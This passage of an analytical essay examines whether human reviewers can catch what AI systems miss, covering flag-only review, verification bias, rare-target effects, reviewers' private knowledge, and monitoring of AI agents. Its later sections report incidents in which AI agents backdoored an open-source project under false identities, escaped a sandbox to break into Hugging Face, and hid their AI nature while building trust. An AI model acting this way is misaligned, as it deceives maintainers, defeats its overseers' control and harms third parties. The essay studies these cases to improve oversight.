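Showing people some of an AI's failures might keep them alert, if they trust it because they rarely see it fail. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people relied less on an AI that made mistakes from the start. But when Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, people's performance did not differ meaningfully.

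Participants in that experiment had to notice the early errors for themselves. An organisation that plants faults in a reviewer's work, as Ghanem recommends, can tell the reviewer afterwards which ones they missed. That feedback might matter more than the errors themselves, so Beck and colleagues' null result is only weak evidence against the practice. Planted faults would still be useful for measuring the catch rate even if they did not improve it.

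Paying people for accuracy hasn't helped much either. Bonuses had no meaningful effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment and didn't reduce over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' study.

Participants' existing attitudes to AI were the best predictor of performance in Beck and colleagues' experiment. The researchers measured these attitudes a week before the task to avoid influencing how people did it. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. Choosing sceptical reviewers may therefore help, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign scepticism, and sceptics may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they work.

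The effect of accountability is harder to judge from these experiments because, although a bonus rewards accuracy, nobody had to defend a decision to a superior or answer for a missed threat. Making reviewers answerable could encourage them to look more carefully. It could also encourage them to defer to the AI if their organisation blames them for wrongly overruling it but excuses them for missing threats that it also missed. Even reviewers who understood automation bias well would then have good reason to follow the AI to avoid blame.

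## Why reviewing only flagged items cannot recover the machine's misses

Even a reviewer who resists every pressure to follow the AI can judge only the items they see. Many organisations show reviewers only the items the AI has flagged, which we call *flag-only review*. These reviewers never see the AI's misses, so they catch none of them.

The proof is short. Let T be the set of real threats, F the set of items the AI flags and R the set of items the reviewer confirms as threats. Because the reviewer sees only F, everything in R is also in F. The organisation's final detections are the threats in R, so they are all threats that the AI had already flagged. In terms of rates,

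system sensitivity = AI's sensitivity × share of the AI's true alerts that the reviewer confirms

The last term can't exceed 1, so the system can't detect more threats than the AI does alone. Even a reviewer whose errors are independent of the AI's would have a conditional catch rate of zero.

Suppose a company's network produces 1,000,000 events in a month, 100 of which are threats. The AI flags 5,000 events.

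| | Threats | Harmless events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI flags it** | 90 | 4,910 | 5,000 |
| **AI passes it** | 10 | 994,990 | 995,000 |

A reviewer who confirms 95% of the AI's 90 true alerts leaves 85.5 detections on average. If the same reviewer dismisses 4,860 of the false alarms, the share of alarms that are real rises from 1.8% to 63%, which saves the response team a great deal of work. But the company now detects fewer threats than the AI flagged, and nobody has looked at the ten threats the AI missed.

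Reviewers sometimes look beyond the flagged item. An intrusion usually leaves many traces, so an analyst who investigates one flagged event may find others that the AI missed. This is possible only for attacks in which the AI flagged at least one event.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of AI agents. In 29 of them (31%), an agent, tool or checking program flagged something wrong. About 68 runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, so at least 39 contained evidence that a person might have noticed but no flag to prompt a person to look. These counts are approximate because a language model annotated the runs.

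### Why such systems look better than they are

An organisation that investigates only flagged items will usually overestimate how much its AI catches, because the misses are among the items it never checks. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the first test then appears more sensitive and less specific than it is.

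In the example, investigators who check only the 5,000 flags find 90 threats and know of no misses, so the AI's sensitivity appears to be 100%. It would also appear to be 100% if the AI had flagged 40 threats and missed 60. Researchers often overlook this problem, known as verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found it in 54% of 112 studies, and another that found it had gone unrecognised by the researchers in 26% of 145 studies.

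Computer scientists call a closely related difficulty the *selective labels problem*, a term Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their example of bail decisions, we learn whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases them, so court records can't show how jailed defendants would have behaved.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same gap in small-business and personal lending, where he once advised a company. When the AI and a loan officer disagreed, repayment records showed who was right only if the officer had approved the loan, because refused applicants had no repayments to check.

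When a security team replaces an AI defender, the new AI may flag events that the old one passed. If reviewers checked only what the old AI flagged, the old records can't show whether those events are threats or false alarms. A developer who trains the new AI on those records and treats every unflagged event as harmless also trains it to repeat the old AI's misses.

A randomised trial can partly solve this problem. D'Amour explains a proof by Ben-Michael and colleagues that such a trial can measure the difference in accuracy between two ways of making decisions, even when many outcomes remain unknown. The same reasoning applies to threats. If a company randomly splits its events between two arrangements, each half should contain about the same number of threats, so an arrangement that finds ten fewer has missed about ten more. The company still doesn't know how many either missed in total.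 With only about 50 threats in each half, a gap of ten could easily be due to chance, so the trial would have to run for much longer than a month.

### What a random sample can show

The most direct way to count misses is to investigate a random sample of the items the AI passed. But when misses are rare, a sample of ordinary size will probably contain none. In the example, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged events would contain 0.1 threats on average, and about nine in ten such samples would contain none.

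Finding no threats in a random sample of unflagged events doesn't rule out hundreds of misses. If a share p of the unflagged events are threats, the chance that n random events include none is roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. Finding no threats in n events therefore leaves any share up to about 3/n plausible at 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 10,000 events the limit is 0.03%, or about 300 of the 995,000 unflagged events, so the AI's sensitivity could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. This assumes that the person checking the sample recognises every threat in it. If they recognise only 70%, the limit rises to more than 400 misses.

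The sample would need about 258,000 events to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten missed threats. At one minute each, reviewing them would take about 4,300 hours, compared with 83 hours for the flagged events.

Statistical corrections can't supply the missing information. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for verification bias in 1983. It takes the share of verified people who have the condition and applies it to those whom nobody verified, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening* describes. If an audit of 10,000 events finds no threats, the correction estimates no misses and a sensitivity of 100%. If the audit finds one, the correction estimates about 100 misses and a sensitivity of 47%. No result of this audit would give an estimate close to the true sensitivity of 90%. *Statistical methods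 to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* concludes that such methods fail when there are few false negatives, as there are with a good AI defender.

Random samples work much better when misses are common. Lawyers use them in large lawsuits, where software sorts documents into those that may be relevant and those that nobody will read. They read a random sample of the discarded documents and calculate the *elusion rate*, the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Suppose the software discards 500,000 documents, and 15 of the 1,500 sampled are relevant. The elusion rate is 1%, so the discarded pile probably contains about 5,000 relevant documents.

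A low elusion rate alone doesn't mean that the software works well. If the software had found 20,000 relevant documents and missed 5,000, it would have found 80% of them. If it had found only 5,000, it would have missed half at the same elusion rate. The figure can be especially misleading in security, because almost every unflagged event is harmless. In the example, an AI that missed all 100 threats would still have an elusion rate of only about 0.01%.

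### Estimating misses from two searches

Two separate searches can also give an estimate of how many threats both missed. Ecologists use this method to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them and see how many of a later catch have marks. If one search finds n₁ threats, another finds n₂ and they have m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the AI finds 90 threats and a team of analysts, searching without its alerts, finds 40, with 36 threats on both lists. The AI found 36 of the analysts' 40, or 90%, so if those 40 are typical, its 90 detections are also 90% of the total. The estimated total is therefore 90 × 40 / 36 = 100. Together the AI and the analysts found 94, which leaves about six that neither found.

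But the analysts' 40 may not be typical. If both searches mostly find the plain threats, the estimate will be too low. In the earlier example, the same calculation gave about 10 shared misses instead of 70. For the German breast-screening study that used AI as a third reader, the formula gives only one or two cancers missed by everyone, compared with the earlier rough estimate of 35.

The formula can also overestimate the total when analysts deliberately search where they think the AI is weak, because they will have fewer finds in common with it. For flag-only review, the formula is useless. The AI has already detected everything the reviewer finds, so n₂ equals m and the estimated total is always the number the AI found.

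### People miss more when threats are rare

People who review unflagged items can still miss the threats among them. The best-known evidence is *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). In that study, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

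Specialists have the same problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, in which half showed cancer. The group missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work, and the six missed 12% in the session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed earlier, so those tumours were visible enough to find. However, the radiologists also knew that the session was an experiment, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings.

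When threats are rare, people seem to need more evidence before reporting one, but don't seem to lose the ability to recognise them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more inclined to answer that no target was present, but had no consistent effect on how well they could tell targets from other items. The average shift towards answering "no target" may be overestimated, since smaller studies tended to report bigger effects.

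Few of those experiments had targets in less than 1% of trials, whereas in the example one unflagged event in 99,500 is a threat. The closest evidence is from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the paper behind those figures, found that detection fell with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If analysts did as badly, they would find about three of the ten threats by reading all 995,000 unflagged events.

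Many of these misses may be lapses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, showed people the same images twice and concluded that most errors were random. A second look can correct random errors, but it doubles the work. Wolfe's finding also comes from searches for a letter, where the target was always visible.

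Planting threats could help with less effort. Many countries already require airports to insert false images of weapons into scans of real luggage, mainly to train screeners and check their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a similar method improves detection. Students looked for a letter T in 250 images, 10% of which contained one. They found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 images that contained a T and told them afterwards whether they had found it. False alarms remained rare.

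The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. When students searched for both T and O, planting more of one letter helped mainly with that letter. Planted threats should therefore improve detection of familiar attacks more than new ones. They also work by making threats seem more common, so feedback on ordinary items could make threats seem rarer. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger bias towards "nothing there" in experiments that gave feedback after every trial, perhaps because most of the feedback confirmed that answer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

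### Getting people to the right items

Because random audits find so few threats, an organisation that wants to catch misses has to decide where else to look. The table compares four options for the earlier example. We assume that lowering the AI's flagging threshold would flag another 45,000 events, including five of the ten misses. We also assume that 20,000 unflagged events involve administrators' accounts, and that these include six of the ten misses, some of which are also among the first five.

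| Option | Unflagged events reviewed | AI's misses among them | Hours at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | 10,000 | 0.1 | 167 |
| Lower flagging threshold | 45,000 | 5 | 750 |
| All events involving administrators | 20,000 | 6 | 333 |
| Blind parallel review of everything | 995,000 | 10 | 16,583 |

Lowering the threshold is the easiest change, but it reaches only the threats the AI was unsure about. A threat that the AI confidently considers harmless will stay near the bottom of the list. The longer queue can also cancel the gain. The reviewer now sees 95 threats among 50,000 events, and if their confirmation rate falls from 95% to 90%, the company detects 85.5 threats, the same as before.

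Sampling by risk chooses items by something other than the AI's own assessment, such as the power of an account or the size of a payment, so it can reach threats that the AI confidently passed. An attacker who knows the criterion can avoid it, for instance by using an ordinary employee's account. A company could therefore check every administrator event and a random one in 100 of the rest. Each threat found in the random sample would represent about 100, so the company could catch misses and also estimate, very roughly, how many there were.

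In *threat hunting*, analysts start from an idea about how an attacker might behave and search the raw records for signs of it, without waiting for an alert. This can uncover attacks that no fixed rule would flag. But it requires skilled people, and a search that finds nothing may only mean they had the wrong idea.

*Blind parallel review*, which hides the AI's verdict from people judging the same items, is practical in breast screening. At the company in the example, about ten analysts would have to work full time for a year to review one month's events. The company could still use blind review for a small class of events where a miss would be disastrous.

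Outside reports cost the least. A customer may notice a fraudulent payment, or another company may find stolen data for sale. These reports can reveal misses that neither the AI nor the reviewers would have found, but they arrive after the harm and provide little information about attacks that leave no visible damage.

### A simulation of food-benefit reviews

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compares flag-only review with broader checks. SNAP is the American programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors total at least 6% of benefits must cover part of the cost of benefits. A state can reduce its error rate by having experienced staff check cases before it pays, but they don't have time to check every case.

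The simulation used real errors from government audits. Auditors had randomly sampled households, interviewed them again and collected new information about their circumstances. This is expensive, but it avoids selective labels because auditors investigate cases whether or not anyone suspects an error.

Chohlas-Wood simulated three methods. In the first, an AI flags particular discrepancies and staff check only those. In the second, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and staff search the riskiest cases without being told what is wrong. In the third, the combined method, staff check the AI's flags and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk. The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) that started at or above 6% each method brought below it.

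| Method | Main assumptions | AI flags every error visible in the file | AI can also detect unreported information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags only | 19 | 21 | 27 |
| Risk-based review | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Combined | 26 | 27 | 27 |

Errors that leave no trace in the file limit flag-only review more than the AI's failure to flag errors that do. Under the main assumptions, the AI flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace. Raising that to 100% helps only two more jurisdictions, because an applicant's undisclosed job leaves nothing in the documents for the AI to flag. In Massachusetts, staff run out of flags to check while the error rate is still above 6%.

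Flags still make review less expensive. Where both risk-based and combined review reached the target, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much, partly because staff had to search for errors that might not exist. But flags can also lead staff to stop searching too early. Combined review didn't reach the target in Washington, D.C., partly because staff who had checked a flag didn't look for other errors in the same case. A version that let them search the unflagged parts of those cases did reach it, although that version usually cost more elsewhere.

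These figures depend on assumed abilities, since Chohlas-Wood didn't test an actual AI or reviewers. The assumptions about reviewers may be too generous. In the simulation, a ten-minute check of one part of a case has a 50% chance of correcting every error in that part, including income that the applicant never reported. A reviewer who reads only the documents the AI read would seldom discover an undisclosed job. They would have to interview the applicant again or ask an employer, as the government's auditors do.

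## What people know that the models are not given

When an employer tells a caseworker about an undisclosed job, the caseworker has information that the AI never received. Private information like this is probably the best reason to expect a person to catch what an AI misses.

Extra evidence can help a reviewer catch what the AI misses, even if both reason in exactly the same way. Suppose 100 threats look ordinary in a company's records and the AI misses all of them. A reviewer who reads only those records and reasons as the AI does will miss them too. But suppose 30 of the threats also leave a sign outside the records, such as a stranger in the server room. A reviewer who notices two-thirds of those signs will catch 20 threats. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, checkers fail together because the same cases are hard for both. Extra evidence can make a case easy for one checker while it stays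 hard for the other.

### Skill, local knowledge and observation

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, we can recognise a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how. An experienced analyst may likewise sense that something is wrong with a log before finding the reason. But tacit skill makes human judgement less independent of a model's than it might seem, because a model can also learn from examples without an explicit rule, as face recognition systems do. A radiologist who spots tumours by eye is also using the same image that the AI receives.

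Local knowledge is harder to copy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather everything people know about their own time and place. A bookkeeper may know that a supplier closed last month, or that the manager who supposedly approved a payment was on holiday. An invoice that looks normal to the AI can then look absurd to the bookkeeper. People don't write most of this down because they don't know in advance which details will matter.

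People can also go and look. A nurse can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, and an auditor can count the boxes in a warehouse. This often takes no special skill, and a sensor could sometimes do it. The advantage is that the evidence comes from a separate source, so a fault or forgery in the AI's data doesn't affect it.

All of this is separate from people's authority to decide what a system should do, which doesn't depend on their knowing anything extra.

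### Testing for private knowledge

Comparing an expert's accuracy with the AI's won't show whether the expert has private knowledge, because an expert can know something useful and still use it badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a model in which the outcome is the sum of two quantities, X and U, plus random noise. The algorithm is given only X and uses it as its estimate. The expert sees both quantities but notices only their signs, counting 1 for a positive and −1 for a negative. We have added example numbers and left out the noise.

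| X (both see it) | U (only the expert sees it) | Outcome | Algorithm's estimate | Expert's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | −1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| −10 | 1 | −9 | −10 | 0 |
| −10 | −1 | −11 | −10 | −2 |

The expert is off by 9 every time and the algorithm by only 1, yet the two estimates together determine the exact outcome. When X is 10, an expert's estimate of 2 means the outcome is 11, and an estimate of 0 means it is 9.

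Alur and colleagues look for this hidden information by comparing cases that are identical in everything the algorithm sees, like the first two rows. Swapping the expert's estimates for those two cases raises the sum of the squared errors from 162 to 170, so the original estimates fitted better. With a single pair that could be luck, so the test takes many pairs, swaps each with probability one half, and repeats the shuffle perhaps 1,000 times. If the expert knows nothing beyond the algorithm's inputs, the original estimates should do no better than the shuffled ones on average. If they are more accurate than nearly every shuffled set, the expert is probably using information the algorithm doesn't have.

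Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient. To judge risk, physicians can consult the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure based on nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or was readmitted within 30 days.

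| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the physicians chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Patients scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Patients scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Judging by these figures alone, it seems a hospital could use the score to decide whom to admit. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been more accurate than the physicians and almost as sensitive.

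But the physicians knew something that the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, swapping the physicians' decisions between the two patients would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. In the other 956, it would have made no difference, because the physicians had treated both patients alike or both patients had the same outcome. If the physicians had been guessing, a split this lopsided would arise less than once in a billion tries, by our calculation. They may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which can make bleeding more severe. A physician can ask about this, but the score doesn't include it and the patient's record may not either.

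We can't calculate the conditional catch rate from this result. In each of the 42 pairs, the physicians admitted the patient who needed it and sent the other home, but any cut-off on the score would have treated both the same way. The physicians caught a miss if the cut-off would have sent both patients home, and avoided an unnecessary admission if it would have admitted both. The 42 pairs could include any mixture of these two cases.

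Admission can also affect what happens to a patient, for example by making an urgent procedure more likely. This could make physicians look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test ignores such effects. However, a separate specialist usually decided on the procedure at these hospitals.

Identical patients are easy to find when the algorithm uses nine facts, but no two mammograms or computer logs are the same. An organisation could instead pair items that the AI scored the same, which Alur and colleagues treat as a special case of their test. A positive result would then show that reviewers add something to the AI's score, but not whether they have private information or make better use of the same data.

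### Measuring how much each side adds

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, go further and measure how much private information is worth. Let R be the best average result that anyone could achieve with a given set of information. The value that a person adds to an AI is then

value added = R(AI's answer and person's answer) − R(AI's answer)

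Suppose an AI gives the same low score to 1,000 items, ten of which are threats. Each missed threat is a loss of 50, and each investigation of a harmless item is a loss of 1. With only the AI's score to go on, the best policy is to pass every item, for a total loss of 500. Suppose a reviewer then marks 30 of the items as odd, and six of those are threats. Investigating only the marked items means a loss of 24 from the harmless ones and 200 from the four missed threats. The total loss falls to 224, so the reviewer's marks are worth 276. If the reviewer had marked 30 items at random, the best policy would be to ignore the marks, and they would be worth nothing.

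This depends on both the person and the AI, so the AI's accuracy alone can't determine it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point about AI assistance. Guo and colleagues tested it by having 421 people estimate house prices with one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. That model reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, and the other by 6.0. This small gap widened when an explanation highlighted where the model was adding information that people lacked, with reductions of 6.9 and 5.3 points.

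Guo and colleagues also compared radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays with the predictions of five image models, using blood tests as the reference standard. The reports and each model's predictions both contained information that the other lacked. In deepfake video detection, however, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value and people's judgements about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions still captured only about 30%.

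We can't add the 15% to the 65%, because the AI's predictions may already include some of what people noticed. The people and the AI also judged the same videos, so neither had much evidence that the other lacked, which may be why people contributed so little here.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided an unusual test outside the laboratory. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses government records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. It labels some of the riskiest calls "mandatory", and staff then need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, often because a database query returned zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and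 Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked whether staff had followed the wrong ones.

| Calls | Share that staff chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| All calls that the tool labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls that it labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Other calls with a displayed score of 11–15 | about 30% |

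Staff overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels. So they had some ability to recognise false alarms, but still followed most of the mistaken labels.

Staff did better when the score was too low, which is closer to an AI defender's miss. Among calls whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Social workers also visited the families. Among calls with a displayed score of 11–15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest.

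The tool clearly influenced staff. Among calls with a correct score in the mandatory range, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. So although ignoring the scores altogether would produce the same pattern, staff were not doing that.

The staff had heard the call, which the tool had not processed, and they could look up the family's records. Those records still contained the correct history even when the tool had read it as zero. This may explain why the staff did so much better than the breast-screening readers in Taib and colleagues' study, who had only the images that the AI had already examined and caught far fewer cancers when the AI left them unmarked.

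De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the staff's decisions mainly with what the tool would have recommended if it had worked properly, so the result is good evidence that people can catch corrupted data but weaker evidence that they can catch a working model's mistakes. The staff's success with scores that were too low may also not carry over to other settings. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland in which judges discounted mistakenly harsh recommendations but tended to accept mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

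### Two attacks on open-source software

Open-source projects publish their code and let strangers propose changes, which a maintainer accepts or rejects. Maintainers often have to judge the contributor as well as the code, and an attacker can exploit this. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in many versions of Linux. Other accounts pressed the overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in early 2024, released versions containing a backdoor. The maintainer's knowledge of Jia Tan was the kind of private information Hayek described, but it made the attack easier.

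Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 while testing the performance of database software, not while reviewing XZ. He noticed that logging in to his machine took about half a second longer than it should, and he remembered some odd errors from automated tests a few weeks earlier. He investigated and traced both to XZ.

Freund had observed the program running and had a good sense of how it normally behaved on his machine. Someone who only read the proposed changes would have had neither kind of information. A monitoring program could easily have recorded the half-second delay, but someone still had to consider it worth investigating. We can't estimate a catch rate from this case, because we don't know how many backdoors have gone unnoticed.

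The second attack came from an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked agents to break into a simulated network. This agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target through a real open-source program called myNetwork. It proposed a change containing malicious code, and it used false identities to press for approval. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

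According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a human maintainer caught the code and refused to approve it. Reuters (2026) later found that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student, had publicly warned about the change before the maintainer rejected it. Demir had been looking for projects to contribute to after more than 20 failed internship applications. He read the proposed change and recognised it as malicious. Two accounts, both controlled by the agent, then insisted he was wrong, and he told Reuters that their arguments made him doubt himself.

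SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Demir settled the question by running the code in an isolated environment and asking Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it. The maintainer then confirmed that the change was malicious and closed it. We don't know how much the maintainer would have noticed without the warning.

Demir had little private information, since anyone could read the code. He contributed attention, suspicion and a direct test, which an AI reviewer could in principle also have run. Claude helped him reach the right answer, so this was a joint check. We also don't know of any AI defender that had examined the change and passed it, so the case doesn't show a person catching something an AI missed. AISI learned of the attack after automated security monitoring flagged unusual traffic and staff investigated it. AISI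 says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance".

Knowing a contributor's history may become less useful as agents learn to build one quickly. Plushcap, summarising a post by the security company Socket, describes an AI agent that proposed 103 changes across 95 projects within two weeks of creating an account. Several major projects accepted its work, and it then cited those contributions when offering its services to other maintainers. It didn't disclose on its account that it was an AI. A maintainer who treats past contributions as evidence of good faith could be easier to deceive than one who examines only the code.

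### What Petrov caught

People often cite Stanislav Petrov as an example of a person catching a machine's error. On 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov judged the reports were false and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

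Petrov used information that the satellite system lacked. He expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the system was new and unreliable, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches. But he used this information to reject a false alarm. If the satellites had missed a real launch, he would have had no alert to question.

His reasoning could have led him to overlook a real attack, since an officer who expects hundreds of missiles might dismiss a genuine launch of five. The ground radar, however, could have detected missiles whether or not the satellites had reported them. To catch what an AI misses, a person needs a source of evidence like this and a reason to consult it when the AI has raised no alarm.

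### When private information is mostly noise

Information that the AI lacks can also make a person's judgement worse. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examined how judges in New York City decided whether to release defendants before trial. The judges saw each defendant in court, while the algorithm had only the case file and criminal record. The researchers also trained a second model to predict, from the recorded facts alone, what a judge would usually decide. If the judges' courtroom impressions had helped overall, this model should have made worse decisions than the judges, but it made better ones. The researchers concluded that the extra influences on judges, such as their mood or the defendant's appearance, were on balance noise.

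Some of these influences have nothing to do with the case. Alur and colleagues cite a study finding that judges gave young offenders longer sentences after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. Others are unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

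Noise can also lower the correlation between a person's errors and an AI's without adding knowledge, as the coin-toss example for SHADE-Arena showed. The pair test and Guo and colleagues' measure can both help detect this, because random decisions would pass the pair test only by luck and would have an information value of zero.

### How the advantage shrinks

Private information stops being private once someone gives it to the AI. A hospital could add blood thinners to its risk model, and a child-welfare hotline could have a language model process its calls. *ComplLLM* (2026) goes further and describes a way to train language models to find useful signals in text that existing decisions haven't used. Much of what an expert now gets from reading case notes could soon be available to the AI too.

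Giving the AI the information that people have would usually be an improvement, because it would catch threats it used to miss. But the remaining misses would be harder for a person to catch, since fewer of them would be obvious from information the AI lacks. Suppose a bookkeeper catches 30 of the AI's misses, 20 of them by knowing which suppliers have closed. If the company gives the AI an up-to-date list of suppliers, the bookkeeper may then catch only ten, even though they are no less skilled and the company is no worse protected.

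The company is less well protected if the bookkeeper's knowledge is lost without being passed to the AI. People learn which suppliers are reliable by dealing with them, and what a healthy machine sounds like by running it. When an AI takes over that work, the people who check it may gradually lose this knowledge, and their replacements may never acquire it. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had learned to assess calls before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would have done as well. They couldn't tell from their study, but it suggests that an organisation should have reviewers keep doing some of the original work, with direct access to the people, records and places that the AI's data describes.

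## Does human detection hold up against deception, volume and stronger models?

An AI agent that misbehaves may conceal what it is doing, take thousands of actions in a weekend and understand the systems it is attacking better than the people watching it. Radiologists reading mammograms don't face deliberate concealment, and the scans arrive at a pace they can manage. The incidents of 2026 provide some early evidence of how people cope with such agents.

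### How the July intrusion came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had been attempting ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which AI agents have to break into software. Roughly 1,200 agents cooperated through an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

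The technical report that OpenAI published in August dates the warning signs. The table combines them with Hugging Face's own account.

| When | What came to light | Who or what noticed first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI staff | About two weeks after the first message |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network | Automated alert at OpenAI | About a day after agents gained administrator access to a software server |
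| 5 July | Agents' control of that server | Automated alert at OpenAI, after the server had failed | Nine days after they gained access |
| By 13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face | AI-assisted monitoring at Hugging Face | At most four and a half days after the first action |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Automated alert at OpenAI | Apparently the same day |
| 20 July | That OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | Staff at the two companies, comparing evidence | Nine days after the break-in began |

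Automated alerts came first in four of the six rows. But OpenAI's staff noticed the message board a month before the first alert in the company's timeline. That comes closest here to people catching what automated defences had missed.

Staff noticed the agents' activity but didn't stop it. After the alert on 27 June, responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the message board and a route through the network, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The exercise required hacking, so signs of hacking may have looked normal. Responders took the compromised server offline on 5 July, but the leaders responsible for incident detection and response still didn't realise that the agents' communication mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face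 breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings as well as a failure to notice them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company first detected the attack with a language model that separates real signals from noise in its security data. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the last recorded action came on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. So Hugging Face's AI defender caught the intrusion, though from OpenAI's point of view an outside party caught it.

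The alert at OpenAI on 19 July concerned activity that played no part in the break-in. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which helped show that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

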